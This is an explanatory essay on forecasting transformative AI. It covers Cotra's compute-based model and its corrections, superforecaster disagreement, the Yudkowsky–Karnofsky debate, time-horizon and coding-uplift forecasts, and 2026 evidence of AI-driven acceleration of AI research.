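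The value of ready(Y) could be low because developers lack other inputs to training, such as data, human feedback or environments, which are simulated settings where a model can practice a task. Cotra thought these inputs would probably not be the bottleneck, but she was far from certain. Planning in detail how to build a transformative model also tends to uncover further problems, such as making the model reliable enough to use unsupervised. Regulation, a global catastrophe or a loss of interest among investors could also stop the research.

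Once the compute is affordable, developers still need time to engineer, train and deploy a transformative model. Hobbhahn guesses that this takes zero to four years. If every lag in that range is equally likely, the toy model's median moves from 2052 to 2054, and the probability by 2036 falls from 12% to about 9%. A two-year lag hardly matters for a date in the 2050s. But the growth rates measured since 2020 put the toy model's median at about 2035, and a two-year lag would then lengthen the remaining wait by about a fifth.

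Other considerations point to an earlier date. Many specialized AI services might together transform the economy, even if none of them were the general model Cotra had in mind. A single model might also be transformative while being far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Such a model would probably cost less to train than one with a balanced, human-like set of abilities. Finally, Cotra's curves for spending, prices and algorithms level off at fixed caps, whereas real progress would more likely slow without stopping.

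She judged that these considerations roughly canceled out in the middle of the century, and rounded the model's 2052 to 2050 for TAI itself. But she thought the model's probability was too high for a date like 2025, because a few years is too little time to collect data, test a system for robustness and satisfy regulators, or to discover a cheaper route. She thought the probability was too low for a date like 2075, since researchers would probably have found a completely different route by then.

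The following values for the two added numbers are invented, but they reproduce this pattern:

| Year | Compute affordable (published forecast) | ready(Y) | cheaper(Y) | TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 2050 | 46% | 85% | 13% | 46% |
| 2100 | 78% | 95% | 40% | 83% |

The correction makes the curve steeper, with less probability on very early and very late dates, while uncertainty about growth rates makes it flatter. A forecaster who accounts for only one of these effects will therefore misjudge how wide the final distribution should be.

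### The superforecasters' much larger correction

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed with Cotra far more about the step from affordable compute to TAI than about her inputs. Their own inputs implied about a 35% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2070, but they gave TAI only a 3.75% chance of arriving by then. To reconcile the two figures, ready(2070) would have to be about 11%, or lower if TAI could also arrive by a cheaper route.

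The contrast is greater for 2100. The forecasters' inputs gave a 60% chance of affordable compute by then, but Hadshar reports that in the survey after the tournament they gave only a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year up to 2100, the survey's test for TAI. That test is easier to meet than Cotra's definition, in which the economy doubles every two and a half years, or grows by 32% a year, so the difference in definitions can't explain the low figure.

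The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation by AI. Judging by their median forecasts for AGI and growth, they saw less than a one-in-three chance of growth above 15% if AGI arrived. Some of their doubt was therefore about AGI's economic effects rather than whether it could be built.

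The survey answers were not very consistent. The probability for 2100 (3%) was lower than the one for 2070 (3.75%), even though the longer period includes the shorter one. The tournament's experts were even less consistent, giving 10% for 2100 and 16% for 2070. Answers also varied with the wording of the question. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least one-half, but 38% agreed with a statement that it would arise by the end of 2072.

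These inconsistencies make the exact figures unreliable, but they are far too small to explain the difference between 35% and 3.75%. Hadshar thinks the forecasters would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. That is a reason to doubt that affordable compute leads to TAI with little delay, but a weaker reason to adopt 3.75%, since the same group badly underestimated spending on training, one of the few relevant forecasts that could be checked against later evidence.

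### Whether the anchors bear on the answer

Brain size and growth rate can vary between runs of a simulation, but every run assumes that these quantities determine the date. Yudkowsky attacked that assumption in an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy. He argued that the brain and an AI system use computation in different ways, so we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. The first successful design might not even have the properties that Cotra estimated, for example if it included a major component that isn't a neural network. In that case, a better estimate of the number of parameters or training examples would not improve the forecast.

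Yudkowsky compared Cotra with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Moravec's critics could have accepted his biology and still denied that a given amount of compute would produce a given result, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra's method had the same flaw. He doubted that anyone would train a brain-sized network on ten trillion examples, and expected that if AI arrived around 2040, it would come from a method nobody yet knew. He also noted that her median was about thirty years away, the proverbial interval for AI forecasts.

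Karnofsky replied that Cotra had not assumed TAI would be built with deep learning. Her calculation estimates when developers could afford one expensive way to build it. By then, someone may have built TAI that way or by a cheaper one, so a new paradigm would bring the date forward without refuting the calculation. Karnofsky thinks TAI is unlikely to come from one enormous run of trial and error. He expects it to come from useful narrow systems that attract money and data, become broader over time, and eventually automate enough research together.

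He contrasts the method with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at a best estimate. Cotra's model omits influences that are almost certain to matter, so he uses it to decide which probabilities he would find hard to defend:

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
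| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

He argues that by 2060 developers will be "swimming in compute" and will have had forty years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then, which he would usually express as a 60% to 65% probability that it had. He lowers this to 50% because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. His probability for 2100 is also below the model's 78%, whereas Cotra expected the true probability late in the century to be above the model's. Both accept the same compute estimates, so they differ only in their judgments outside the calculation.

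The two sides disagree less than one would expect from the tone of the exchange. Karnofsky concedes that the report gives someone with independent reasons to expect TAI soon no argument for changing their mind. They still disagree about whether the expensive route would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, while Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar was a strong contender.

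Language models have since improved far beyond GPT-3, which favors Karnofsky on this point but doesn't settle it, because developers have also changed how they train and use the models. As for the thirty-year pattern, Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was forty years away and that other people who used the report had medians of fifteen years or less. He also considered Moravec's forecast impressive for 1988, when most people thought human-level AI was very far off.

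### When capability no longer comes from one training run

Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward for success. Cotra's framework can include this, because she counted each attempt, over the full effective horizon, as one training example and assumed that the number of examples grew with model size as it does in other training. Using data from the reinforcement-learning runs of the time would have changed the requirement by about one OOM (2.7 years in the toy example), which is small compared with her uncertainty about the horizon.

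Run-time compute is harder to include in the forecast, because a model can reach the same ability with less training if it uses more compute on each answer. The requirement then becomes a set of combinations of training and run-time compute. If, for illustration, a hundredfold increase in run-time compute could replace a tenfold increase in training compute, the training run in the toy example would become affordable 2.7 years sooner, but using the model would cost a hundred times as much.

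At Cotra's central estimate of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and her 2025 price of compute, an hour of the model's work costs about $90. If the model needed a hundred times as much compute, an hour would cost $9,000, too much for almost any job a person could do. Her price forecast lowers these costs to about $1.40 and $140 by 2040. A developer might pay $140 an hour for an important research result, but the model could not replace most workers at that price.

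A forecaster can keep a single training threshold by counting gains from run-time compute as algorithmic progress. The date when training becomes affordable may still be useful, but the calculation leaves out the cost of running the model at large scale.

Another problem is that AI abilities are uneven, so no single amount of training compute marks the point where AI can do "software work", and the same is probably true of the whole economy. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a person would need. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks, and a third to half as long on typical internal tasks at AI companies. The same model can therefore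 handle tasks 40 to 60 times as long in one kind of software work as in another.

### Time horizons and compute growth

Newer forecasts estimate dates from what AI systems can already do. The simplest extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially in those years, so slower compute growth could break the trend.

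Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how large the effect would be. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments. Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, the model implies that one rate is proportional to the other:

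**future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)**

If compute growth halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from two-hour tasks to a month of full-time work takes a little over six doublings, so the wait would increase from 3.7 years to about 7.5. If researchers' labor contributes to algorithmic progress, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth slightly less, by about 45% instead of 50%.

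Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute growth slows from about 2028, as it does in OpenAI's spending projections. For 80% reliability, they estimate a delay of seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

One test of the model compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since the models in each family share algorithms. Horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate across families and benchmarks, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within these groups. However, the test covered only two families, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The theory also leaves out run-time compute and rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own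 software so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware.

### From time horizons to research speed-up

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, combines observed AI abilities with a compute threshold. Its model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take, so its compute requirement is based on the abilities of actual AI systems instead of on the human brain.

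The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement. They prefer the one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The other uses AI companies' revenue.

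They also give a simple version that needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. METR's controlled study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029. Estimates of the present uplift vary widely by method, as do estimates of the early rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's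 model.

The project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, the project's earlier scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, his median was November 2027.

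On November 5, METR published an investigation it had conducted inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Overall progress sped up much less, which is a reason not to treat such self-reports as a measure of research speed.

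Effective compute across the industry had been growing by about 1.03 OOM a year, of which 0.56 came from physical compute. If benchmark scores rise in proportion to OOM of effective compute, a 1.9-fold acceleration in scores means effective compute is growing by almost 2 OOM a year. By a rough calculation, if physical compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve about 25-fold a year instead of threefold. A model with a fixed rate of algorithmic progress can't produce such a change. The finding also fits poorly with Whitfill and colleagues' theory, but doesn't refute it, because faster growth in compute for experiments could explain part of the acceleration.

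METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Dates in late 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's findings to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, one that would make a company's human researchers dispensable.

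Several of the methods give similar dates, but most rely on the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 makes the median later, because the acceleration then has to be more gradual.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she concludes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

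| Forecast | Milestone and date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 | Compute slows as OpenAI projects; no software-only singularity |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 (80% range January 2027 to April 2030) | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder in January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | Same |
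| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder in January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | Same |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35% to 65% for AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | Acceleration compounds; naive extrapolation |

Others found the November update too confident. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in acceleration can greatly shift such dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the evidence, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability also grew far more slowly between June and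 October than those trends predicted.

The important question is whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Redwood Research thinks it is a factor of two or three and not growing quickly. With a seven-month doubling time, a constant factor of three delays a milestone by only 11 months. If the gap is widening, ability in real work is growing more slowly than the benchmarks indicate, and the delay would be longer for harder milestones. The two sides also rely on different companies, so both could be right about the companies they describe. METR's acceleration comes from Anthropic, while the objection uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures.

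None of these milestones is TAI in Cotra's sense. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would speed up software research first, and TAI would still require the world economy to grow about ten times as fast. Forecasters who start from AI abilities don't have to estimate the compute requirement, but they still have to estimate the step from those abilities to faster economic growth, about which the superforecasters were most skeptical.
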